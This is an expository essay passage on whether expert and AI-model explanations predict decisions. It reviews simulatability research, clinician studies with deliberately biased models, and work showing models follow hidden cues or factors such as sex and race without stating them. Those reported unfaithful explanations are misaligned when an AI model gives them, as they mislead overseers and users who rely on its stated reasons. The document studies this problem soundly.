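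Experts may have less to report than students about how they reached a decision. Ericsson and Simon note that when people repeat a process, they tend to automate it, until they have few or no intermediate steps left to notice. A student may work through an ECG segment by segment, while a cardiologist sees at once that it is normal.

Asking people for reasons can also change their decisions. According to Ericsson and Simon, this happens only when people have to put into words something they would not otherwise have attended to. This will often be the case for experts, whose processes are largely automatic. Phillips and colleagues cite research in which giving a verbal explanation interfered with people's decisions. They also describe lie-detection studies in which people did better when researchers measured their judgements indirectly than when they had to say outright whether someone was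 lying. A hospital that required a reason for every verdict might get slightly worse verdicts in some tasks.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase that Nisbett and Wilson's title reverses. Perception offers the clearest examples. Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, note that radiologists learn to recognise breast cancer largely from labelled examples, because the patterns are too subtle and varied for exact rules. Few can describe what they see precisely enough for someone else to reach the same diagnosis.

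Hegdé and Bart studied this by training experts from scratch. They used "digital embryos", computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, and divided them into two categories, P and Q. Trainees sorted the shapes and learned after each attempt whether they were right, but nobody gave them a rule. On average they needed about 760 attempts over 16 days to become reliable. They then sorted more shapes and wrote an explanation of each decision, meant to let a stranger make the same decision without help.

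Four novices tried the task with different kinds of help. Without help, they did no better than chance. The experts' explanations improved the novices' performance modestly. The experts' verdicts alone improved it more, and adding the explanations to the verdicts did not improve it further. The same material did not help when the researchers presented it as the work of other novices, so the novices seem to have relied heavily on the experts' authority.

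The most useful explanations pointed to one place on the shape, such as a shadow on the right of the neck that was darker in P than in Q. Explanations of the overall look, such as "P is smooth, dark and curvy", tended to be useless. The experts were poor at judging which of their explanations were useful. Hegdé and Bart give five examples of failed explanations, and in three of them the expert had also put the shape in the wrong category. Those experts still rated their explanations between 84 and 99 out of 100 for how well they accounted for the decision. Five selected examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that an expert can be wrong and still be very satisfied with her reasons.

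Experts could perhaps learn to point to particular places, which could make their explanations more helpful to novices. But Hegdé and Bart warn that this might also make the explanations misleading, because an expert who decides by overall shape would be naming a detail she didn't use.

Only thirteen people took part in these experiments, and two weeks of practice produces only modest expertise. Cardiologists also have an established vocabulary for ECGs, whereas nobody has one for digital embryos. The trained sorters may have known what they were looking at but lacked the words for it, and the experiment could not distinguish this from not knowing. Part of the difficulty also lay with the listeners. Three novices who later completed the training thought the same kind of explanation accounted for decisions much better than they had thought before training, although they had understood the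 sentences the first time. Phillips and colleagues report a similar gap in courtrooms, where jurors misunderstand or are prone to confuse most types of explanation that forensic scientists give.

### When the expert has not seen such a case

An expert who can't explain her decisions may still make good ones, so we need to know when to trust her judgement without an explanation. Psychologists who study skilled professionals at work tend to admire intuition, while those who study errors in the laboratory tend to distrust it. Leading figures from the two groups compared their evidence and agreed that intuition deserves trust only when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert can observe are reliably related to what happens next. She must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice, with feedback on whether she was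 right.

A cardiologist reading ordinary ECGs may meet both conditions, because the heart obeys stable physical laws and an ultrasound scan soon shows whether she was right. For a rare leak of a heart valve, the signs may be just as dependable, but she has seen too few cases to learn them well. For the man on the new drug, the signs themselves may no longer be dependable, and more practice on other patients would only strengthen the wrong habit. She may still feel just as sure, since the psychologists also agreed that the feeling of being right is not a reliable sign that a judgement is right.

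In *On Being an Expert* (1992), Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch describe experiments in which expert and less experienced bridge players played against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change was to let whoever had played the lowest card in a round play first in the next one, whereas in ordinary bridge the winner does. Deep changes of this kind disrupted the experts more than the novices, at least at first. Experts plan several rounds ahead, and those plans depend on who will lead.

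A bridge expert's explanation of last week's play could have been both faithful and sound. She led a low heart to let her partner win the round, which was a good reason under the old rules. The researchers told the players in the experiment that the rules had changed, but doctors often have to discover such a change for themselves.

Experts can treat even physically identical cases differently. In *Knowledge Partitioning* (2000), Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced bushfire commanders to predict how simulated fires would spread. Fires tend to move with the wind and uphill, so the two tendencies conflict when a light wind blows downhill. When the researchers presented a fire as one the crew had to bring under control, the commanders nearly always expected it to follow the wind. When the researchers presented an identical fire as a back burn, which firefighters light to starve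 an advancing fire of fuel, the commanders expected it to climb the slope against the wind.

Each prediction comes with a sound reason. A commander who says that fire follows the wind is right, and that rule may well have guided him. A listener would expect him to apply it to the next fire with the same wind and slope, but he might apply a different rule if that fire has a different purpose. Lewandowsky and Kirsner explain this by proposing that experts can store knowledge in separate parcels that contradict one another, and that context determines which parcel they use. Asking about one fire won't reveal the contradiction, so a reviewer would have to present the same fire under both descriptions.

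Despite these results, some experts can handle problems outside their routine. Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), distinguished routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately but have only a limited ability to deal with new kinds of problem. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones when conditions change. For example, a cook who knows that the egg in a recipe holds the mixture together can look for another binder when the eggs run out.

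Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to develop adaptive expertise when their tasks vary, when they can experiment without much depending on the result, and when those around them value understanding as well as speed. On this view, a cardiologist who has seen many unusual patients, and had time to work out why their ECGs looked as they did, should cope better with the new drug than one who has read ten times as many ordinary ECGs. That is plausible, but the distinction between adaptive and routine expertise does not provide a success rate, and the same person may be adaptive in one part of her work and routine in another.

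Adapting also requires noticing that something is different. The NIST assessment by Phillips and colleagues found, under its knowledge limits principle, that people, including experts, are generally poor at estimating their own accuracy or how they compare with others. But people's estimates fall when a task gets harder, and they often know they have made a mistake without anyone telling them. An eyewitness's confidence also predicts accuracy if not too much time has passed and questioning has not contaminated the memory.

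This is real self-knowledge, and it should help most when a case feels difficult. A cardiologist will hesitate over a blurred trace, but the man on the new drug has a clean, normal trace, which is among the easiest for her to read.

### What an expert's good reasons are evidence of

Two cardiologists might explain why they cleared the first man. One says that his trace was normal. The other says the same, but adds that a normal trace would have been less informative if he had been taking anything that alters the heart's electrical signal.

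The second explanation shows that she knows how the sign works and when it can fail. A colleague can check both claims against what is known about hearts, even if neither played a part in her verdict. The explanation is also useful when the second man arrives, because it gives a reason to ask what he takes. The experiments on stockings and faces show that people misreport the causes of their judgements, but someone who is wrong about why she reached a verdict can still be right about how the heart works.

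The same explanation is much weaker evidence about what she will do. Stating an exception in conversation is a different task from remembering it during a busy clinic, and the fire commanders presumably could have explained that fires obey the same physics whoever lights them. The shorter explanation also doesn't show that the first cardiologist would miss the problem, because he may have learned to be uneasy about certain patients without being able to say why. To find out which of them is more likely to catch the drug's effect, a hospital would have to look at how each has handled patients on other unfamiliar drugs, or give them both test cases in which a normal trace is misleading.

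## Do AI models' explanations predict what they do on other cases?

A language model can answer thousands of test cases and explain each answer, which is more than a cardiologist would have time for. Researchers can therefore check on a large scale whether the model's explanations match what it does in later cases.

The usual test measures simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's answer on another case. The model answers a question about one case and explains its answer. The observer, often another language model, sees the answer without the explanation and predicts how the first model will answer a question about a related case. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. The researchers put the related case to the first model and count how many predictions were right with and without the explanation.

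Suppose a model predicts that a man of 45 has no heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. Someone who reads that explanation will expect a different answer for a man of 65 with the same symptoms and test results, while someone who sees only the first answer has to guess whether age affects the model's answer. If the model gives the same answer for both men, the explanation was misleading.

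Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to test whether a model's free-text explanations predict its answers in other cases, although the idea is older. In one example, someone asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Anyone relying on that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said no.

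Human annotators used explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict how the models would answer follow-up yes/no questions. When an explanation implied an answer, the annotators were right about 77 to 84 per cent of the time. But the explanations implied an answer to only a little over half of the questions, even though language models had written the questions after seeing the explanations.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Plausibility had almost no correlation with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers (about 0.02, where 1 is perfect). So a reader who finds an explanation convincing has learned very little about whether the model's other answers will be consistent with it.

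### Measuring the gain

Being right 80 per cent of the time is impressive only if the observer would have done worse without the explanation, which Chen and colleagues did not measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is the accuracy with it, their measure is

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

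The normalised gain is the improvement in an observer's prediction accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, the normalised gain is 8/30, or about 27 per cent, but the observer is still wrong 22 per cent of the time. A score of 1 means that the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means that they make no difference, and a negative score means that they make predictions worse.

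Mayne and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by how well it predicts what the model does on other cases. But an unfaithful explanation can still predict well when features are correlated, and a faithful one can be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a printout of all the model's weights, which nobody could use to predict anything. GPT-5.2 once explained that it had picked one of two outcomes arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it didn't help an observer predict what the model would do on other cases.

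### Results for eighteen models

Mayne and colleagues tested eighteen models on 7,000 pairs of cases, a thousand from each of seven datasets. In six of them, the models had to judge whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer had come back, whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer had opened a savings product. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Five language models acted as observers.

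Explanations improved the predictions for every model. The normalised gain ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives percentages for Qwen 3 0.6B and six other models.

| Model | Predictions right without explanation | Predictions right with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
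| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The gain rose steadily with model size in the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend, and letting a model reason for longer made little difference. The experiments date from January 2026, and without a clear trend they offer little basis for guessing how newer models would score.

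The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent across the models for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on written questions about social stereotypes, where the gains were 9.4 and 2.9 per cent. Explanations may be less informative on ethically charged questions, but these datasets differ in too many ways to establish that.

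Some of the gain may reflect the observers' tendency to expect changes that did not happen. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, observers wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with one. An explanation could have this effect by making the model seem unlikely to change its answer, without revealing what the answer depended on. The two observers least prone to this error gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

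### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with roughly 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model. The count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong even without the explanation.

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can carry on into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry on. GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and that pedestrians deserve protection even when they cross illegally. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a principle against actively causing harm.

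The related case put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, and both models now chose to swerve. In each case they chose the option in which the men died, though neither explanation had mentioned sex. A reader could have found the stated principles respectable and still have made the wrong prediction.

Each model answered each question only once, so a reversal might be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to measure this effect. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 78 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent, so chance does not explain most of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

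Deliberate concealment of prejudice does not seem to be the main cause either. In the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, which are obviously relevant to income, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer questions, a difference in radiotherapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely, while a difference in the tumour's degree of malignancy, which affected the answers most, had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the relevant facts.

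### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Bellows asked people how details in a job applicant's file had affected their ratings of the applicant. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed these effects about as accurately as the raters did. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check on AI models. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, then had the observers predict again.

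In all five families, a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than outsiders' explanations did. The advantage was largest for the GPT-5 models, with a normalised gain of 35.9 per cent from their own explanations and 31.7 per cent from outsiders'. It was smallest for the Gemma models, with gains of 35.0 and 33.2 per cent respectively.

One pair of cases shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in a junior post would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than three years, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and degree. The second employee in the pair had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted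 each model's answer when they used that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they used the other model's.

Such cases are uncommon enough that outsiders' explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. An observer can therefore get most of the benefit of an explanation from any capable model that argues for the same answer. This may be because the models use similar criteria, or because any reasonable argument for an answer helps an observer guess when the answer will change.

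In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that models have any real insight into their own decisions. They argue that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. The advantage of self-explanations is some evidence against this view. That advantage can't come entirely from models rereading their earlier reasoning, because the Gemma models in the test didn't write any.

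Explanations can give this advantage without introspection, however. A model that writes about length of service for one employee will probably write about it for the next. In the test, the explanation sometimes came before the answer, so it may have influenced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out that asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision. If that happened here, the explanations would help predict the model's answers only as long as it has to explain every one.

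Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise tests that alter an input and check whether the answer changes. Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, react to a missing comma, or ignore the altered text and answer from what they learned in training. Mayne and colleagues addressed some of these problems by measuring chance variation and using real records, which avoids absurd combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. They also tried three versions of the instructions with one model and got gains of 26 to 30 per cent. Sensitivity to trivial details could still explain some of the failed predictions.

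### How close the test cases are

In six of the seven datasets, the two cases in a pair differ in at most two of the 8 to 13 listed features, and both come from the same collection of records. Mayne and colleagues chose such near cases because predictions about distant cases depend on knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer would have to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

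This is a sensible way to test faithfulness, but it removes the main difficulty of a novel case, which is that the answer may depend on something missing from the first explanation, such as the effect of a new drug.

Mayne and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen 3 32B, on cases that differed in up to three and then up to five features. The normalised gain fell steadily as the distance between cases grew. One would expect this decline if explanations are accurate mainly for similar cases, but testing one model can't show how fast the gain falls in general.

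Counting features can also miss that a case is new. The heart disease records list a patient's age, sex, chest pain and test results, but not his medicines. A man on the new drug could therefore match the first man on every recorded feature. An observer would then predict that the model gives both men the same answer, and would probably be right, but that answer could still be wrong about the man on the drug.

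Simulatability measures how well a model's answers can be predicted, not whether they are correct. In the main test, the eighteen models answered only 48 to 61 per cent of the heart disease questions correctly, when tossing a coin would have got half right. Their explanations still made their answers easier to predict.

The same gap appears in the models' reported confidence, since a confident model was more predictable but no more likely to be right. Explanations raised observers' accuracy in predicting the model's answers by 11.9 percentage points when it reported high confidence and by 4.5 when it reported low confidence. But 57 per cent of high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68 per cent of low-confidence answers. The 68 per cent figure rests on far fewer answers because models rarely reported low confidence.

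Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

### People as observers

All of Mayne and colleagues' observers were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the task to 28 volunteers, who predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-ups to yes/no questions. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without explanations to 63.4 per cent with them, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations came in a second round, so seeing the question again may have contributed to both increases.

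Language models doing the same kind of task gained far more, roughly 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On questions that both answered, a language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time. Results from AI observers may therefore greatly overstate how much a human reader learns. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 a good substitute for people, but their annotators only had to decide what answer followed from the explanation.

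The volunteers' notes show that explanations helped when they applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one follow-up was about free school lunches, and the explanation for the original answer had mentioned a programme that provides them to eligible pupils. But when an explanation assumed a condition that the follow-up changed, volunteers often didn't know how to apply it. In one case, GPT-4's explanation was that someone could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the volunteer couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still give the same answer.

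Some follow-ups reversed an assumption in the original question. For example, a question about a visit by the king of France might become one about what would happen if France had a president instead. Volunteers correctly predicted 36 per cent of GPT-4's answers to such questions without the explanation and 40 per cent with it, both worse than tossing a coin. These are still short general-knowledge questions, but they resemble novel cases more closely than a question about a patient who is ten years older does.

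A persuasive detail in an explanation could also mislead people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

### Which kinds of explanation help most?

A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared explanations that models write about themselves with feature attributions. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For the feature attributions, a tool altered parts of each passage to find which words or sentences most affected the answer, and the researchers put the results into plain sentences. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini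 predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, with its key word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Pointing to a sentence in the passage was more useful than giving the reasons the model wrote afterwards. The rewritten attributions were more fluent but produced much smaller gains than a plain statement of which sentence mattered.

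The large gain from chains of thought is harder to interpret because other studies did not find it. Chen and colleagues saw no clear difference between chains of thought and reasons written afterwards, and in Hong and Roth's earlier study the reasons written afterwards did slightly better. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen models, the short explanation shown to users was more useful than the chain of thought. The chain of thought was more than five times as long, so the useful part may have been hard to find.

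The Wikipedia test may have favoured chains of thought because both questions were about the same passage. In one example, the model's reasoning included the fact that the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when that office was founded, so the reasoning almost supplied the answer. Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict what a different model would do. The Llama model's reasoning added 24 points to predictions about Llama itself and an average of 18 to predictions about the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help little on an unrelated question.

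In a further experiment, however, Hong and Roth trained smaller models on the explanations as well as the answers. Chains of thought were the only kind of explanation that consistently helped the smaller models imitate the original model. They argue that leaked answers alone are unlikely to explain this. But these results come from one dataset and three small models, and they do not show that a chain of thought reveals how a model would handle something new.

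### Influences that models leave out

A chain of thought could, in principle, mention everything that affects the answer. Researchers test whether it does much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. They add a cue to a question, such as a hint that the user favours a certain answer, and check whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the cue. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) and Chen, Benton and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) both found that a model can follow such a cue without mentioning it.

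Mayne and colleagues argue that this method is becoming less informative because the cues influence leading models less often. If a cue doesn't affect a model, the model's explanation has nothing to disclose. A low number of undisclosed cues may then mean only that the cues no longer work, and the explanations could still omit other influences. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

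A model's explanation can also leave out ordinary facts about a case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked as an executive earned more than $50,000. Its long explanation covered her occupation, hours, age, education and the pay gap between men and women, but not her race or marital status. When the woman was black and divorced but otherwise the same, the model predicted that she earned less. Because both features changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered, but the explanation had mentioned neither.

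### Stating a principle and failing to apply it

GPT-4's explanation about pork in Morocco left out nothing obvious. It was a good reason for the answer about the BLT and applied equally well to pork belly, but GPT-4 did not use it there. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) call a related failure "Potemkin understanding", in which a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it.

A student who can explain a rule can usually apply it, and examiners rely on this. The bushfire commanders who predicted different paths for identical fires show that this is not always true, even of experts. The link may be weaker still for a language model, because its training text contains many correct explanations that it could reproduce. A correct explanation from a model is therefore weaker evidence of competence than the same explanation from a student.

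A model can write out its steps and still misapply a principle. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that chains of thought can be fluent but wrong when the problem differs from those in the training data.

A developer can look for such failures by asking the model to apply its stated principle to several other cases. One question about pork belly exposed the problem with GPT-4's explanation. But the developer has to think of the right question, and one who has never heard of the new drug will not think to ask about patients who take it.

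## Do explanations help people catch errors, or only raise confidence?

A developer can keep questioning a model, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually has to decide whether to accept its advice based on one answer and one explanation. An explanation helps her catch errors only if she rejects more wrong advice with it than she would without it. If it makes her more willing to accept all advice, right or wrong, it has only raised her confidence.

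Researchers define overreliance as accepting wrong advice, so a study can measure it only if some of the advice given is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they showed participants only correct advice. A participant who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanations would have done at least as well as one who studied them.

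### The feeling of understanding

People overestimate their understanding even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after participants tried to write out how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who feels they understand a cardiologist's explanation may likewise overestimate their understanding until they try to write the explanation out.

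Giving an explanation can also persuade the person who gives it. In a 1991 review, the psychologist Derek Koehler found that people who explain why a claim might be true come to believe it more. He suggested that they temporarily treat the claim as true, which makes the alternatives harder to see. A cardiologist who explains to a patient why his heart is healthy may therefore become more confident that it is, without having learned anything new about it.

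An explanation may raise trust even when it gives no information. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, and found that people trusted a system about as much with these as with real ones. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made users more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In Hong and Roth's prediction task, too, volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

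Raising people's confidence can be useful. If a model is right nine times in ten and doctors ignore half of its advice, an explanation that made them trust it more would improve their decisions, even if the explanation contained no useful information. Researchers therefore have to give people both good and bad advice to find out whether they can tell the two apart.

### Clinicians and a biased model

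Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients whose lungs were failing, with symptoms, lab results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with predictions from an AI model. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation based on the X-ray image.

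Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added to or took from that figure.

| Predictions from | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt much more than the standard model helped, and explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. That recovery was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations might have slightly increased the loss or reversed more than half of it.

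According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction. But *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) points out that a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area a model used, not what it detected there. A busy clinician might see a highlight somewhere on the chest and assume the model had detected something relevant.

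Researchers have used the same kinds of tool to find serious faults in models. Abgrall and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined what influenced the outputs of models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images. Some models relied on the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray, or on how the patient was positioned. A closer look at another model, which predicted deaths in intensive care, showed that a visit from a priest was a strong sign that a patient would soon die, which would mislead the model if the pattern of visits changed. The people who found these faults were studying the models, whereas Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose one patient at a time. A strange feature is easier to recognise as a fault when it recurs across many patients.

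Explanations also add little in some other medical studies. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In another of the review's studies, 118 people who were not medical experts rated their own understanding, trust and satisfaction higher with counterfactual explanations than with two kinds of feature attribution.

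### Good explanations of wrong answers

Better explanations may improve decisions by showing people what is wrong with an answer, or they may just make wrong answers more convincing. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) examined this in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, using questions about short passages of text. They first had 40 people write explanations or highlight the words that supported an answer. They then showed 136 other people an AI system's answers, half of them wrong, with explanations from people, ChatGPT or feature-attribution tools. Two control groups saw no explanations.

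Participants found highlights chosen by people more helpful than those chosen by the attribution tools. Yet the group shown explanations from one of these tools, integrated gradients, scored highest, despite rating them lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. The two groups without explanations also scored higher than the groups shown human highlights or ChatGPT's explanations. None of these performance differences was statistically significant, so the ranking may be due to chance. There was stronger evidence that participants who trusted the AI less performed better.

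That relationship is partly due to the study's design. Half of the answers were wrong, which favored participants who distrusted the system. With a more accurate system, the trusting participants might have done better than the distrustful ones. Participants also had some ability to detect the errors, since they rated explanations of right answers as more helpful than explanations of wrong ones.

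A helpful highlight could still mislead. Suppose a passage says that two countries signed a treaty in 1848 and that it took effect in 1849. Someone asks when it took effect, and the AI answers 1848 and highlights the sentence about the signing. That sentence is about the right treaty and gives a year, so the reader may accept the answer without checking. A reader who sees only scattered, irrelevant words highlighted is more likely to read the passage.

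Pafla and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis, whose researchers found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, partly because so many lacked a proper comparison group. Across those nine, adding explanations to AI advice had no significant effect on how accurately people classified cases. Some explanations may have helped while others did harm, so the average doesn't show whether a particular explanation is useful.

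### Cases unfamiliar to the model

People might do better at catching errors in novel cases, because they may know things the model never learned. A model trained only on older defendants may apply the same patterns to a teenager without any sign of trouble, whereas a person knows something about teenagers. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether people could supply the knowledge the model lacked.

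They used three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release by being rearrested or failing to appear in court. In the second, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using the records that ProPublica had analysed in its criticism of COMPAS. In the third, people read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

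The researchers trained a simple model for each task on only part of the data. The pretrial model was trained on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter texts were unfamiliar to the models. The table shows the percentage of right answers that people and models gave when they worked separately.

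| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Biographies | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

For each task, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 online workers and split them into six groups. One group worked without AI. Two saw explanations only while practising, then judged the real cases without help. The other three saw the model's prediction and an explanation for every case. Some explanations were static and used colours to show which features or words had counted for or against the prediction. Others were interactive and let participants change a defendant's age or delete a word to see whether the prediction changed. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

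On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller, and some groups did slightly better than the model in the pretrial task, but no group did significantly better in any task. Much of the narrowing in the two criminal justice tasks came from the model getting worse. Its predictions for young defendants were not much better than tossing a coin.

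People were also less likely to agree with the pretrial model's wrong predictions when defendants were young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising the model's mistakes in such cases. But the guesses of the group that worked without AI also matched the model's wrong predictions less often when defendants were young, and that group couldn't have been recognising mistakes in predictions it never saw. The groups that saw predictions and explanations agreed with wrong predictions about young defendants more often than the group that worked without AI. No group saw predictions alone, so the predictions, the explanations or both could have caused this harm.

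Liu and colleagues expected interactive explanations to help people criticise the model, but participants who had them were not significantly more accurate in any task than those with static explanations, and they accepted wrong predictions about as often. They also took longer, about 12 minutes against 7 for the other groups. Even so, participants in both criminal justice tasks found the AI's assistance more useful when they could experiment with it.

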